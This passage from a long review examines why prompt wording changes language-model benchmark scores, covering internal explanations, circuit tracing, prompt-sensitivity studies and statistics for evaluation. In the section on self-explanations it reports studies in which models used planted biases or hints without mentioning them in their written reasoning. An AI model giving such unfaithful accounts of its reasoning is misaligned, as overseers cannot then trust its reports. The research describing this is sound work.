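The Star Trek explanation has a more basic problem, because the prompt did not beat an empty system message on the evaluation questions. If a suggestion of competence helped, messages such as "You are an expert mathematician." should help too. When Battle and Gollapudi tried their 60 messages on Mistral-7B without asking for reasoning, all 60 got the same score on the first 25 questions. On 50 questions, 59 of them tied. The model got one more question wrong with the remaining message, which called it a professor of mathematics and told it to take a deep breath before solving the problem. A difference of one question means nothing by itself, but these results show no sign that suggesting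 competence helps. Battle and Gollapudi did not look for a mechanism inside the models, although this is possible because the models are open.

The filler explanation makes much better predictions. It fits the previous section's findings that filler before the question does not help and that small models need dots more on longer 3SUM lists. Pfau and colleagues also retrained only the last attention layer of a model to answer with fewer dots. Its results improved steadily with more dots, reaching 98% with 60% of them. But the explanation does not predict that scrambled filler works less well than counting, since both provide the same kind of extra positions.

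Copying the dots' stored values between questions changed DeepSeek V3's answers, so the explanation passes the second test for that model. The third test is unresolved because nobody has measured how much of the accuracy gain depends on those values. The fourth test has not ruled out every rival explanation. Qwen3-235B kept a small gain even when its filler could not attend to the question, so extra positions for working on the question can't be the whole explanation in every model.

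### A small average gain can have several causes

Suppose a new phrase raises a score by three points on 1,000 questions. The model gets 90 more questions right and 60 others wrong, for three different reasons:

| Invented reasons for the changes | Gained | Lost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model writes out more steps | 45 | 10 | +35 |
| The scorer can read more of the answers | 25 | 5 | +20 |
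| The model interprets ambiguous questions differently | 20 | 45 | −25 |
| Total | 90 | 60 | +30 |

A researcher who found only the first reason could say that it explains 117% of the gain, since it accounts for 35 extra right answers and the total gain was 30. But it would account for only 55 of the 150 changed answers. The third test is therefore weak when gains and losses nearly cancel, and the researcher should also report how many individual changes the explanation predicts.

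With better tools, researchers could rerun the prompts enough times to see which changed answers reflect more than random variation, then use internal measurements to group those answers by cause. But if a gain has three causes, no tool will reduce them to one, so this difficulty will probably last.

An explanation of one phrase's effect may also fail when another phrase is added to the prompt, and testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Inside a model, combined effects are sometimes easier to predict. Yavuz tested all 4,096 combinations of 12 neurons in each of several small models, and a combination's effect was typically about 80% of the sum of its neurons' separate effects. Few pairs of neurons had a joint effect far from the sum of their separate effects. If someone found the internal causes of two phrases' effects, they might be able to predict the combined effect without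 testing it. Until then, people will have to test the combinations they intend to use.

### Different prompts, different circuits?

One explanation can't cover two wordings if the model solves the task differently for each. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports evidence that this happens. The researchers divided single tasks into variants, some of which differed in sentence structure, and traced a circuit for each variant from 600 prompts. The circuits often failed on other variants of the same task. For some pairs of variants, neither variant's circuit worked on the other, which is the best evidence for separate mechanisms.

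Circuits that merely look different are much weaker evidence. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a copying task in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D, later sees A B C again, and must predict D. They built the sequences from tokens of varying frequency and traced 75 circuits in five Pythia models. Circuits for rare and common tokens had different connections, but the connections found for one frequency group also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

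Even tracing the same group again produced a different circuit. The tracing program removes connections one at a time, and when two routes can do the same job, a tiny difference may determine which one it keeps. To test whether their method could detect separate mechanisms, Makou and colleagues trained small models to use one of two rules depending on a cue, and the method did find the difference in those models.

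They also found that a common way of testing circuits overstates their accuracy, because it keeps every outgoing connection from a selected component, including ones that the tracing program excluded. This raised the apparent accuracy of some circuits by up to 85 percentage points. Better tests can fix this, so some of the current confusion about separate circuits should be temporary.

A third possibility is that the model uses the same components for different wordings, but to different degrees. Yang, Li and colleagues tested this in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026), using simple tasks such as naming a country's capital or a word's opposite. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy at finding opposites varied by a factor of four between prompts. The researchers applied the logit lens to the output of each attention head and looked for words that describe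 the task. For "The capital city of Japan is", some heads gave words such as "cities" instead of the answer. On average, prompts with written instructions and prompts with worked examples shared 73% of these heads.

The heads were more active when the model answered correctly. Yang and colleagues then replaced the heads' outputs on failed prompts with average outputs from successful prompts, multiplied by a chosen amount. This corrected some of the failures and made other heads, which retrieve facts, favour the right answer more strongly.

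This is one of the few internal explanations of why equivalent prompts give different accuracy, and it passes part of each test. It predicts that an ambiguous example should weaken the signal for the intended task, and this is what happened. In one prompt, the model had to name the maker of each product, but one example paired a missile, the Hwasong-6, with North Korea. The model then gave "America" for the Bluesmobile, a film car, when the expected answer was Dodge. The heads for the intended task were less active, and those for naming a country were more active.

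The heads could restore between 10% and 90% of performance, depending on the task, so for some tasks the explanation leaves out most of the cause. Multiplying a signal until the answer changes shows that a strong enough signal can fix the failure, but the original failure may have had another cause. Yang and colleagues call their account partial, and it covers tasks that a word or two can describe. It doesn't yet explain why a cheerful sentence would change the score on a mathematics test, where the task is already clear.

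### Several explanations can fit the same behaviour

Researchers sometimes find a circuit that reproduces a model's behaviour and call it the explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether such an explanation is unique. They trained a tiny network on XOR, a rule that gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could follow this rule in several ways, including:

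XOR = (A or B) and not (A and B)

XOR = (A and not B) or (B and not A)

The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, so the team could try every possible circuit. They found 85 that reproduced the rule perfectly. They then listed the ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logical steps, an average of 536 per circuit.

Starting from a proposed algorithm did not solve the problem. The team took two algorithms for XOR and searched for places in the network whose values changed as each algorithm required. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. Sun and Toneva (2026) point out in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* that matching a proposed algorithm is necessary for a correct interpretation but doesn't guarantee one.

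When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several rules at once reduced the number, perhaps because it left fewer spare neurons. Language models are much larger than these toy networks but also learn many more tasks, so it is hard to guess from the toy results how many explanations a language model would allow.

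Yavuz found alternative sets of neurons in real language models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. To answer one question with "Scar", the model first had to identify Simba as the main character of *The Lion King*. Copying in the values that 12 neurons had when the model processed a question about the main character made it answer "Simba" instead. In Qwen3-1.7B, four of the 12 were enough. Yavuz repeated this with other two-step questions and looked for two sets with no neurons in common that could each change the answer. Such sets existed for 3 of 10 questions in Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 in Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 in Gemma-3-1B.

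Separate sets were more common when the model was unsure. They existed in 13 of 15 cases where the model only slightly preferred the right answer and in 4 of 13 where its preference was strong. Yavuz chose the line between slight and strong after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs confirmation. If it holds, wording effects would be harder to explain, because a small change in wording is most likely to change an answer when the model is already unsure.

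Méloux and colleagues note that someone who wants to predict or control a model may not need a unique explanation. Two circuits that predict the same output for every known prompt may still predict different outputs for a new one, and a further test can then show which is right. If their predictions match for every possible prompt, a person choosing a wording can use either. Someone who wants to know what the model computes has a harder problem, which Méloux and colleagues compare to physics, where two formulations of classical mechanics describe the world differently but predict the same experimental results.

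Some ambiguity may be permanent, but today's methods leave more of it than necessary, and stricter ones should reduce the number of candidate explanations. Sun and Toneva developed a method that tests whether two models use the same algorithm by comparing their internal values, without naming the algorithm. They tried it on hand-built transformers that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 once. On a scale from 0 to 1, four designs that sort the list had an average similarity of 0.43 to one another and only 0.01 to two designs that count.

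### Components that make up for one another

Removing a component can have little effect even if the model normally uses it. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers disabled one attention layer in a language model, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so might teach it to cope with missing parts.

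*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured the same thing for single attention heads in Pythia-1B, using a million tokens of its training text. For many heads in the later layers, other components partly compensated when the head was removed. Suppose a head adds 2.0 to the right answer's logit, but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.5. Other components have made up the remaining 1.5, so someone who looked only at the final answer would greatly underestimate the head's normal role.

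Researchers can partly correct for this compensation by measuring what a head contributes before they remove it, or by removing its replacements too. The compensation was imperfect and varied between texts, so no fixed correction will work. Models will probably keep having overlapping components, but this is one of the more manageable difficulties because researchers can measure it.

### Closed models and self-explanations

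Outside researchers cannot run any of the internal tests on a model whose developer keeps the weights private. Brauer and colleagues therefore could not check whether Claude, Gemini or GPT models use filler the way DeepSeek V3 does. The developers of those models could run the same tests themselves.

An open model can stand in for a closed one, but the two may work differently. Sun and Toneva compared models on a task that involves naming the person who receives something. Pythia models of very different sizes seemed to use the same algorithm, but the average similarity between the Pythia and GPT-2 families was only 0.13. A small model may therefore be a reasonable guide to a larger one from the same family, but a much poorer guide to another company's model.

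Asking a closed model why a phrase changed its answer is not a reliable way to find out. Brauer and colleagues review several studies of whether written reasoning reveals what influenced an answer. In one, Turpin and colleagues put a bias into the worked examples, and the models wrote plausible reasoning that didn't mention it. In another, Chen and colleagues put hints in the prompts of reasoning models, which often used a hint without mentioning it. In some settings the models mentioned the hints they used less than 20% of the time, though in others the rate was much higher. Models are probably even less likely to report the effect of an ampersand between two examples, which is much harder to notice than a hint.

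Training may make models more open about hints, but wording effects pose a further problem because they are differences between two runs. A model that answers a rude prompt has no record of how it would have answered a polite one. If shown both answers afterwards, it could guess at a reason, much as a person could. That guess may be worth testing, but it is not evidence about the cause.

### Behavioural and internal evidence

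In a position paper for the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, Holtzman and Tan argue that experimenting with prompts is a science in its own right, comparable to the study of animal or human behaviour. They distinguish it from prompt engineering, in which people look for a prompt that works without trying to explain why. A scientific claim about prompts must be one that an experiment could disprove, such as that asking for step-by-step reasoning raises mathematics scores.

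Holtzman and Tan base much of their case for prompt experiments on past discoveries. People found both chains of thought and models' ability to learn from worked examples by trying prompts. Internal explanations came later, if at all. For example, researchers noticed that transformers copy earlier text, and only later described the attention heads that do it. Prompt experiments also work on models of any size, including closed ones, while internal methods are hard to apply to large models and complicated behaviour. Holtzman and Tan add that looking inside a model doesn't make a result objective, and cite several studies that found sparse autoencoders unreliable.

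Holtzman and Tan see sensitivity to wording as useful for research. A model with little context must infer what the writer wants from small cues, so changing those cues one at a time can show what the model responds to. For example, by carefully varying the request, researchers found that GPT-4 could decode a simple letter-shifting cipher but had trouble encoding with it. Holtzman and Tan say that repeating prompt experiments on other models separates general abilities from the quirks of one model. By that standard, most of the gains from tone, personas and emotional phrases described in earlier sections are quirks.

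The best argument for evidence from inside the model is that several internal processes could produce the same answers, and experiments with prompts can't show which one produced them. For example, the two formulas for XOR give the same output for every input, so no choice of inputs can show which one a network uses. With filler, only blocking attention inside the model showed that Qwen3-235B's small gain did not come from working on the question. Holtzman and Tan describe critics who make different objections to prompting, that it lacks mathematical rigour or that people can keep adjusting a prompt until they get the score they want.

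Internal evidence is therefore necessary for identifying the computation behind a wording effect, but it is not always sufficient. Méloux and colleagues could inspect and change every neuron in their XOR network and still could not narrow the possible explanations to one. Holtzman and Tan want to use internal methods alongside prompting. They think prompting is best for showing what a model does and suggesting why it learned to do it, while internal methods are best for showing how the model's parts do it.

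Prompting has already given a useful answer for the separators between worked examples. Someone writing a prompt for Llama-3.1-8B-instruct can name the separator in the prompt without knowing which attention heads are involved, but anyone who wants to repair the model would need to find those heads.

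## Choosing which prompts to test a model with

Most wording effects have no known cause, so people testing a model usually don't know why some prompts work better than others. They can use one fixed prompt, average the scores from many prompts, or search for the prompt that scores highest or lowest. These choices can give very different scores for the same model.

### Four scores from one set of answers

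Suppose a tester asks a model five questions in three wordings each:

| Invented results | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | right | right | right |
| Question 2 | right | right | wrong |
| Question 3 | right | wrong | right |
| Question 4 | wrong | right | right |
| Question 5 | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Score | 60% | 60% | 60% |

A fixed prompt gives the score of one column. The average is the mean of the three scores, and the best and worst are the highest and lowest. Here all four are 60%, even though the answers to three of the five questions change from prompt to prompt.

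Some studies find the best and worst wording of each question separately. The model gets only question 1 right in every wording, so its worst-case score is 20%. It gets four questions right in at least one wording, so its best-case score is 80%. None of the three wordings would produce either score if used for every question.

| Choice | Suits | Cost | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed prompt | A product that will use that prompt | One run of the benchmark | The prompt may favour some models |
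| Average over many | Comparing models that people will prompt in many ways | One run per prompt, or fewer with estimation | It depends on which prompts are included |
| Best found | Learning whether a model can do a task at all | A search and a held-out test | Luck and extra searching raise it |
| Worst found | Uses where a failure does serious harm | A search | It can only fall as the tester tries more wordings |

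### One fixed prompt

Benchmarks traditionally come with one prompt, which testers use for every model. This can be unfair, because a prompt that suits one model may not suit another. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) measured how much formatting alone matters in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. They varied capital letters, spaces, punctuation and the numbering of options on 53 tasks, and left the instructions and examples otherwise the same.

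In one of the most extreme cases, the task was to sort short passages into four types of stereotype. Llama-2-7B got 4.3% right when the words "passage" and "answer" had colons after them and 82.6% when they did not. Guessing would give about 25%, so the colons seem to have pushed the model towards wrong labels. Most differences were much smaller. With ten random formats per task, the median gap between the best and the worst was 7.5 percentage points.

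Most of these figures come from comparing the probabilities of the answer options, which Hua and colleagues later found can exaggerate sensitivity. But the gaps were even larger when Sclar and colleagues scored answers by matching text instead.

Formatting also changed which model scored higher. When either Llama-2-13B or Llama-2-70B led by at least two points in one format, there was a 14% chance that the other would lead by at least two points in a different format. In 76% of these reversals, both leads were statistically significant. Su and colleagues later found that they could make any of the models they compared rank first on MMLU just by changing the character between the worked examples.

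A benchmark's original prompt may also overstate how well some models perform. Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues compared original instructions with many paraphrases in *State of What Art?* (2024). On 7 of 10 simple language tasks, Alpaca-13B's score with the original instruction was more than one standard deviation above its average over the paraphrases.

A fixed prompt is still the right choice for a company that has already written the prompt for its product, because the company only needs to know how models perform with that prompt. Sclar and colleagues also accept a single format for this purpose, as long as it works well enough in the larger system.

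### The average over many prompts

Mizrahi and colleagues argued that comparisons between models should use many prompts. They had GPT-3.5 write an average of more than 200 instructions for each of 25 tasks, and a member of the team removed the 10% to 16% that were wrong. They tested 20 models on these tasks and 14 others, collecting about 6.5 million answers.

Tiny edits to a prompt could have opposite effects on closely related models. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered Flan-T5-large's performance by 28% on average and raised the larger Flan-T5-XL's by 46%. On one task, the model T0pp ranked first with one instruction and ninth with another. This is an extreme case, because the researchers chose the two instructions whose rankings agreed least. They also tested each instruction on only 100 questions, so chance accounts for some of the changes in rank.

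Averaging scores across instructions reduces the influence of any one instruction, but the result still depends on which instructions the tester includes. An average over well-written paraphrases is a poor guide to how a model performs for users who make a lot of typing errors. Ideally, the prompts would be a sample of what users will write. An average can also hide very low scores on a few prompts, so reporting the spread is useful too.

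The other problem is cost, since testing 100 prompts in full takes 100 runs of the benchmark. Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, introduced a cheaper method called PromptEval. It tests each prompt on a small share of the questions and estimates the remaining results:

1. List the prompts and questions, and decide how many answers the budget allows.
2. Choose the prompt with the fewest answers so far, then the question with the fewest answers among those not yet tried with that prompt. Run and mark this pair, and repeat until the budget runs out.
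3. Use the results to estimate a number θ for each prompt, which is higher for better prompts, and a number β for each question, which is higher for harder questions.
4. Use these numbers to predict the chance of a right answer for every pair not yet tested.
5. Combine the real and predicted results into a score for each prompt, then look at how the scores are distributed.

The prediction in step 4 uses a formula from educational testing:

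P(right answer) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − β)))

If a prompt has θ = 1 and a question has β = 2, the predicted chance is about 27%. For an easier question with β = 0.5, it is about 62%. The estimated score in step 5 is:

score = (right answers observed + sum of the predicted chances for untested questions) / number of questions

For example, suppose a model is tested with one prompt on 20 of 1,000 questions and gets 14 right. If its predicted chances of answering each of the other 980 correctly add up to 646, the prompt's estimated score is (14 + 646)/1,000, or 66%. The method can also use features of the text, such as a numerical summary of a prompt's meaning, to improve its estimates of θ and β.

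Polo and colleagues report that they accurately estimated the distribution of scores across 100 prompts on MMLU using the compute of two ordinary runs, 2% of what testing every prompt in full would take. They suggest reading the median as typical performance, the 95th percentile as what an expert prompt writer could achieve, and the 5th percentile as what a user unskilled at writing prompts might get.

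The formula assumes that a better prompt improves the chance of success on every question. Real prompts often help on some questions and hurt on others, as in the politeness test by Meincke and colleagues. PromptEval can still estimate a prompt's total score well, because many of its errors on single questions cancel out, but its prediction for any one question may be badly wrong.

### The best prompt found

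To find out whether a model can do a task at all, an evaluator should look for the prompt that brings out its best performance, a process known as elicitation. A low score with a poor prompt doesn't show that the model lacks the ability. Developers choosing a model for a product also care about each candidate's best performance, since they can pick a prompt for each one.

Comparing models on their best prompts can give a different result from comparing their average scores across prompts. On the simple language tasks, Mizrahi and colleagues found that models based on Llama did about as well as those based on Google's T5 when each model had its best instruction. The Llama models had lower average scores because many instructions worked badly with them.

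As earlier sections explain, a prompt found by searching needs to be tested on held-out questions. A fair comparison also requires an equal search for each model. If a company tries 200 prompts on its own model and one on a competitor's, part of its lead may come from the search. Reporting each model's 95th-percentile score across a fixed set of prompts, instead of its best score, is one way to reduce the influence of a single lucky result.

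Gradually improving a prompt may not work well, at least for formatting. Sclar and colleagues made two small formatting changes in a row and checked whether accuracy moved in the same direction both times. It did in about 33% of cases, as would be expected if the three scores were in random order. An improvement from one change therefore did not predict an improvement from the next.

They instead treated the search like a choice between slot machines with unknown payouts. The program keeps a range of plausible accuracies for each format, draws a random value from each range, and tests the format with the highest draw on another 20 questions. It tests formats that do well more often, but still occasionally tests those whose accuracy is uncertain. It uses half of its tests to find the best format and half to find the worst. With 320 formats and about 51,000 answers, the estimated gap between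 best and worst was within one point of the true gap, compared with an error of about four points when the answers were divided equally among the formats.

### The worst prompt found

The worst score is useful when a bad prompt could do real damage and the developer can't control how people word their prompts. For example, Sclar and colleagues think a report on a model that classifies stereotypes should include the range of accuracy that ordinary users might encounter.

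The worst score depends strongly on the number of prompts, since trying another prompt can lower it but never raise it. When Sclar and colleagues increased the number of formats from 10 to 20, they expected the gap between the best and worst scores to grow by at least five points on about 17% of the tasks. Two worst scores are therefore comparable only if they come from the same set of prompts. A 5th percentile avoids this problem because it stabilizes as the number of prompts grows.

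Choosing the worst wording separately for each question makes the dependence much stronger. Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Wording Effect* with a system called BenchDrift. They tested eight open models of 7 to 34 billion parameters on 500 problems each from GSM8K, MMLU and a set of hard mathematics problems. One language model reworded the problems, another discarded rewordings that changed the correct answer, and a third judged the responses. The rewordings included polite requests, changed names, new paragraph orders and stories about farmers or detectives. The paper gives an average of 20.2 rewordings per problem in one place and roughly 13 in another.

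Phi-4's reported GSM8K score of 93.4% came from the original wording. It got only 38.2% of the problems right in every wording and 99.2% right in at least one. Across all the models and benchmarks, the gap between these worst and best cases averaged 74.7 points.

A model can have a very low worst case even if each rewording does little harm. Suppose every rewording independently breaks 3% of the right answers:

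| Rewordings tried | Right answers that survive all of them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 97% |
| 5 | 86% |
| 20 | 54% |
| 100 | 5% |

Phi-4 kept 41% of its right answers on GSM8K. Twenty independent rewordings would be enough to produce that result if each made the model lose about 4.4% of its right answers. Phi-4's score with the worst single type of rewording could therefore be far higher than 38.2%, so that figure shouldn't be read as the score it would get with a badly worded test.

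The best case is just as misleading on multiple-choice questions. A model that guessed at random among four options each time would get 99.7% of the questions right at least once in 20 attempts. The best cases on MMLU ranged from 89.6% to 97.0%, which is weak evidence that the models knew the answers.

The real losses were not independent. Across all models and benchmarks, the share of correct answers that became wrong after a rewording ranged from 11.7% for changes in whitespace to 48.9% for turning the problem into a series of questions. If such large losses had been independent, hardly any answers would have stayed correct through 20 rewordings, so the same problems must have failed repeatedly.

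The figure for whitespace also suggests a missing control. Each model answered each wording once, at a temperature of zero. Thakur and colleagues say this removes the variation between runs, but a trivial change to the prompt can still alter the course of a long chain of thought. If a model is unreliable on a problem, almost any change may turn a right answer into a wrong one. Sampling several answers to the original wording would show how many problems the model sometimes gets wrong without any change.

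Some of the rewordings may also have changed the problem. In the paper's main example, the original states that one book is 5 mm thinner than another. A reworded version begins, "How much less thick is the third book than the second book?" Phi-4 replied that it didn't have enough information. The paper prints only part of this version, but if the rest doesn't give the 5 mm either, Phi-4 was right. This example belongs to the type of rewording that hurt performance the most.

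No human checked the rewordings or the judge's marks, and Thakur and colleagues call this the most important open question about their exact numbers. When they used other language models for the three supporting roles, the average share of problems that went from right to wrong fell from 45.9% to as low as 34.0%. The tested models' ranking by sensitivity hardly changed, so the study is more reliable for comparing models than for measuring how sensitive each one is.

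### How much of the variation comes from the prompt

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, tried to separate the effect of the prompt from the difficulty of the questions. They made four kinds of change to six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU and GPQA:

- damage to words, such as typos, missing small words, extra spaces and split words
- padding, which means adding five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at each end
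- additions, such as a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanation
- paraphrases written by GPT-4o

The table shows how far each model's average score fell, in percentage points, with the most harmful change of each kind:

| Model | Damaged words | Padding | Additions | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
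| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |

For most of the models, damaging words or adding padding did much more harm than paraphrasing. One reason may be that GPT-4o's paraphrases were clearer than the originals. Damaging words also had six chances to produce a bad result, while each other kind of change had three.

By default, each word had a 50% chance of getting a typo, a much higher rate than most people's. Human annotators and a model judge found that almost all of the damaged questions still contained the necessary information, but they saw the original beside the damaged version, while the tested models had to work out the meaning without it.

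GPT-5 was an exception because it lost more from paraphrases than from padding. Its loss varied widely between benchmarks, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7 to 12.4 points. The researchers ran it with minimal reasoning, and it scored 74.0% on the unchanged questions, while the much smaller Qwen3 32B scored 81.5%. These results may therefore be a poor guide to how GPT-5 performs with its normal reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5 scored slightly higher with extra spaces or line breaks than without them.

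To measure the influence of the prompt, Romanou and colleagues count each right answer as 1 and each wrong one as 0, then split the variance of these results into two parts:

total variance = variance between questions' average results + average variance within each question

The prompt's share is the second part divided by the total. In the table of five questions above, the total variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Questions 2, 3 and 4 each have a variance of ⅔ × ⅓ ≈ 0.22, and the other two have none, so the average variance within a question is 0.133. The prompt's share is 0.133/0.24, or 56%, although the model got the same score with all three wordings. A large share means that many individual answers change with the wording, but the benchmark score can still stay almost constant.

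Romanou and colleagues found a share of about half for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. They ran each prompt only once, so the share includes any variation that would have occurred with an identical prompt, and they describe it as an upper bound on the effect of the changes. Running each prompt several times would have let them estimate the variation between runs and subtract it.

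They also compared the rankings of the six open models, leaving out Claude and GPT-5, before and after each change. The order changed in 63% of cases, but this counts even a swap between two neighbouring models with almost equal scores. One such swap in a list of six lowers the rank correlation from 1 to 0.94. Without worked examples, adding spaces around punctuation gave an average correlation of 0.91, equivalent to between one and two such swaps. Padding with line breaks gave 0.63, a much more serious change.

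The harm from a wording change can also depend on the task. When Romanou and colleagues split words in programming problems, models copied the broken words into their code, which failed to run. Llama 3.3 70B's score on these problems fell from 47.6% to 1.8%. As with Phi-4's unreadable JSON, the low score is weak evidence about the model's underlying ability.

### Does sensitivity fade in stronger models?

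In Brittlebench, whether stronger models lose fewer points depends on how the prompt is changed. Padding lowers the score of Llama 3.1 8B by 21.6 points and those of the two commercial models by less than 2, though a few of the models in between don't fit the trend. Damaged words lower every model's score by between 6 and 10 points, and the strongest models don't clearly lose less than the others. This is less surprising than a large effect from a line break, since damaged text is harder for people to read too.

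Reasoning gave Claude Opus 4.5 only slightly more protection. In a separate test with typos, missing words and extra spaces, its accuracy fell by 2.8 points without a written chain of thought and by 2.4 points with one.

Thakur and colleagues conclude that the effect of rewording changes sign as models improve. Weak models had more wrong answers that became right, and strong models had more right answers that became wrong. They add that the best models' scores depend most on the wording. However, a model that already gets 93.4% right has only 6.6 points left to gain, so part of this pattern is inevitable. A fairer comparison divides the losses by the number of right answers and the gains by the number of wrong ones. For GSM8K, their figures give:

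| Model | Reported score | Right answers lost in at least one rewording | Wrong answers corrected in at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94.8% | 60% | 81% |
| Phi-4 | 93.4% | 59% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.6% | 68% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.6% | 77% | 85% |
| Mistral-7B | 48.4% | 94% | 83% |
| Granite-34B-Code | 48.0% | 97% | 78% |

Rewording corrected a similar share of wrong answers for all of these models, so the strong models gained little mainly because they had few wrong answers. They also lost a smaller share of their right answers than the weak models did. On this benchmark, the evidence suggests that stronger models are less sensitive to wording, the opposite of what the paper concludes. On MMLU, the models lost more similar shares of their right answers, from 71% to 88%, and the strongest model was near the bottom of that range.

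A more convincing finding is that the eight models largely agreed on which types of rewording did the most harm, with an average rank correlation of 0.77 between pairs of models. Sclar and colleagues had found only weak agreement about formats. The two results are compatible, because BenchDrift's types range from extra whitespace to a complete restructuring of the problem, and a drastic change is likely to hurt any model. Models may still disagree about small differences between ordinary formats.

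Size alone doesn't reliably make a model less sensitive to its prompt. When Su and colleagues tested separators, the larger Llama 3.1 model's MMLU score varied almost as much as the smaller one's. On common-sense questions, the gap between the best and worst character was 40 points for the larger model and 29 for the smaller one.

Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, found a similarly mixed pattern with questions about images. They combined four ways of labelling the answer options with four kinds of punctuation after the label and three ways of separating the options, which gives 48 formats. They also rotated the order of the options so that a preference for one position would not affect the results. On a test of fine visual detail, the scores were:

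| Model | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 72.7% | 81.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 78.9% | 81.5% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 32.3% | 36.3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 41.8% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5.2-nano | 57.2% | 61.4% |
| GPT-5.2-mini | 67.6% | 71.8% |

The larger Qwen model varied less than the smaller one, while the larger Gemma model varied more. Both GPT-5.2 models varied by 4.2 points. Some of that variation may be chance, because the highest and lowest of 48 equally good formats would differ by about 4.5 points if each score had an independent random error of one point. One GPT-5.2 model did better than the other in every format, but the smaller Qwen model beat the larger one in 7 of the 48.

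The newest commercial models in these studies, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 and the GPT-5.2 models, all date from 2025. Their results are a reason to test newer models with several prompts, but can't show how sensitive those newer models are to prompt wording.

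## Reading a benchmark score that depends on wording

People usually want a benchmark score to support a claim that goes beyond the prompts in the test, such as that one model beats another, that a model can do some task, or that a model cannot do a dangerous one. An unexplained wording effect weakens all of these claims, but by very different amounts.

### What an explanation would add

An explanation lets people predict results for untried prompts. For example, Leviathan and colleagues' account of why repeating a prompt helps implies that the gain should be largest when the answer options come before the question, so someone writing a new prompt in that order can expect a gain before testing it. Nobody has a similar account of the effect of separating worked examples with an ampersand, so a model's scores with 30 separators are little help in predicting its score with another.

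A tester who can't explain why wording changes a score can generalise only to prompts like the ones in the sample. One reply is that this is enough, because pollsters can predict an election without explaining why people vote as they do. A tester could predict an average score from a random sample of prompts in the same way.

If a company draws 100 prompts at random from its users' real requests, the mean score is a sound estimate of the model's average performance for those users, whatever makes scores vary with wording. But most of the studies in earlier sections used prompts written by researchers, language models or formatting programs, and nobody knows how closely these resemble what users type. Users' habits also change, and a new model needs a new test because wording effects often differ between models.

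A random sample can also miss rare prompts that cause serious failures. If 1% of users' prompts made a model fail badly, a random sample of 100 would contain none of them 37% of the time. If 0.1% did, it would contain none of them 90% of the time. Someone deliberately looking for such prompts is not choosing at random, so the sample can't be used to predict what they will find.

Better models can still be sensitive to wording. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes tests of 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic working as agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions. The agents often handled real technical faults well but could still fail when someone phrased the same request differently. Accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, while a combined measure of reliability, which includes robustness to rewording, improved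 only slightly. The researchers call these findings preliminary because they used few benchmarks.

### Adding the prompt to the error

Suppose a model gets 80% of 500 questions right. If the questions are a random sample of a larger set, the standard error is:

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 500) = 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points

Now suppose that the model's accuracy varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 2 points. For a tester who used one randomly chosen prompt, the total standard error is:

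√(1.8² + 2²) = 2.7 points

Averaging over ten prompts divides the prompt's part of the variance by ten:

√(1.8² + 2²/10) = 1.9 points

The 95% confidence interval is therefore about 75% to 85% with one prompt and 76% to 84% with ten. The same formula gives the standard error for other designs:

| | 1 prompt | 10 prompts | 100 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 questions | 2.7 points | 1.9 points | 1.8 points |
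| 2,000 questions | 2.2 points | 1.1 points | 0.9 points |

With a single prompt, even a million questions would leave a standard error of 2 points, because adding questions does not remove the error from the choice of prompt. Using more prompts reduces that error but does not remove the error from the choice of questions, so on a 500-question benchmark there is little to gain from using more than ten prompts.

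The standard deviation of 2 points is assumed, but it is realistic for older models. Sclar and colleagues found a median gap of 7.5 points between the best and worst of ten formats, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2.4 points if the scores follow a bell curve. A tester has to estimate the standard deviation from the scores, and an estimate from ten prompts could easily be wrong by a quarter. The calculation also treats questions and prompts as separate sources of error, although a prompt often helps on some questions and hurts on others.

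Which sources of uncertainty to include depends on the claim. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the exact questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Estimates of the second are more uncertain because they depend on which questions the benchmark happens to contain. When NIST compared models on GPQA Diamond, some pairs differed significantly on the benchmark's questions but not on the wider population.

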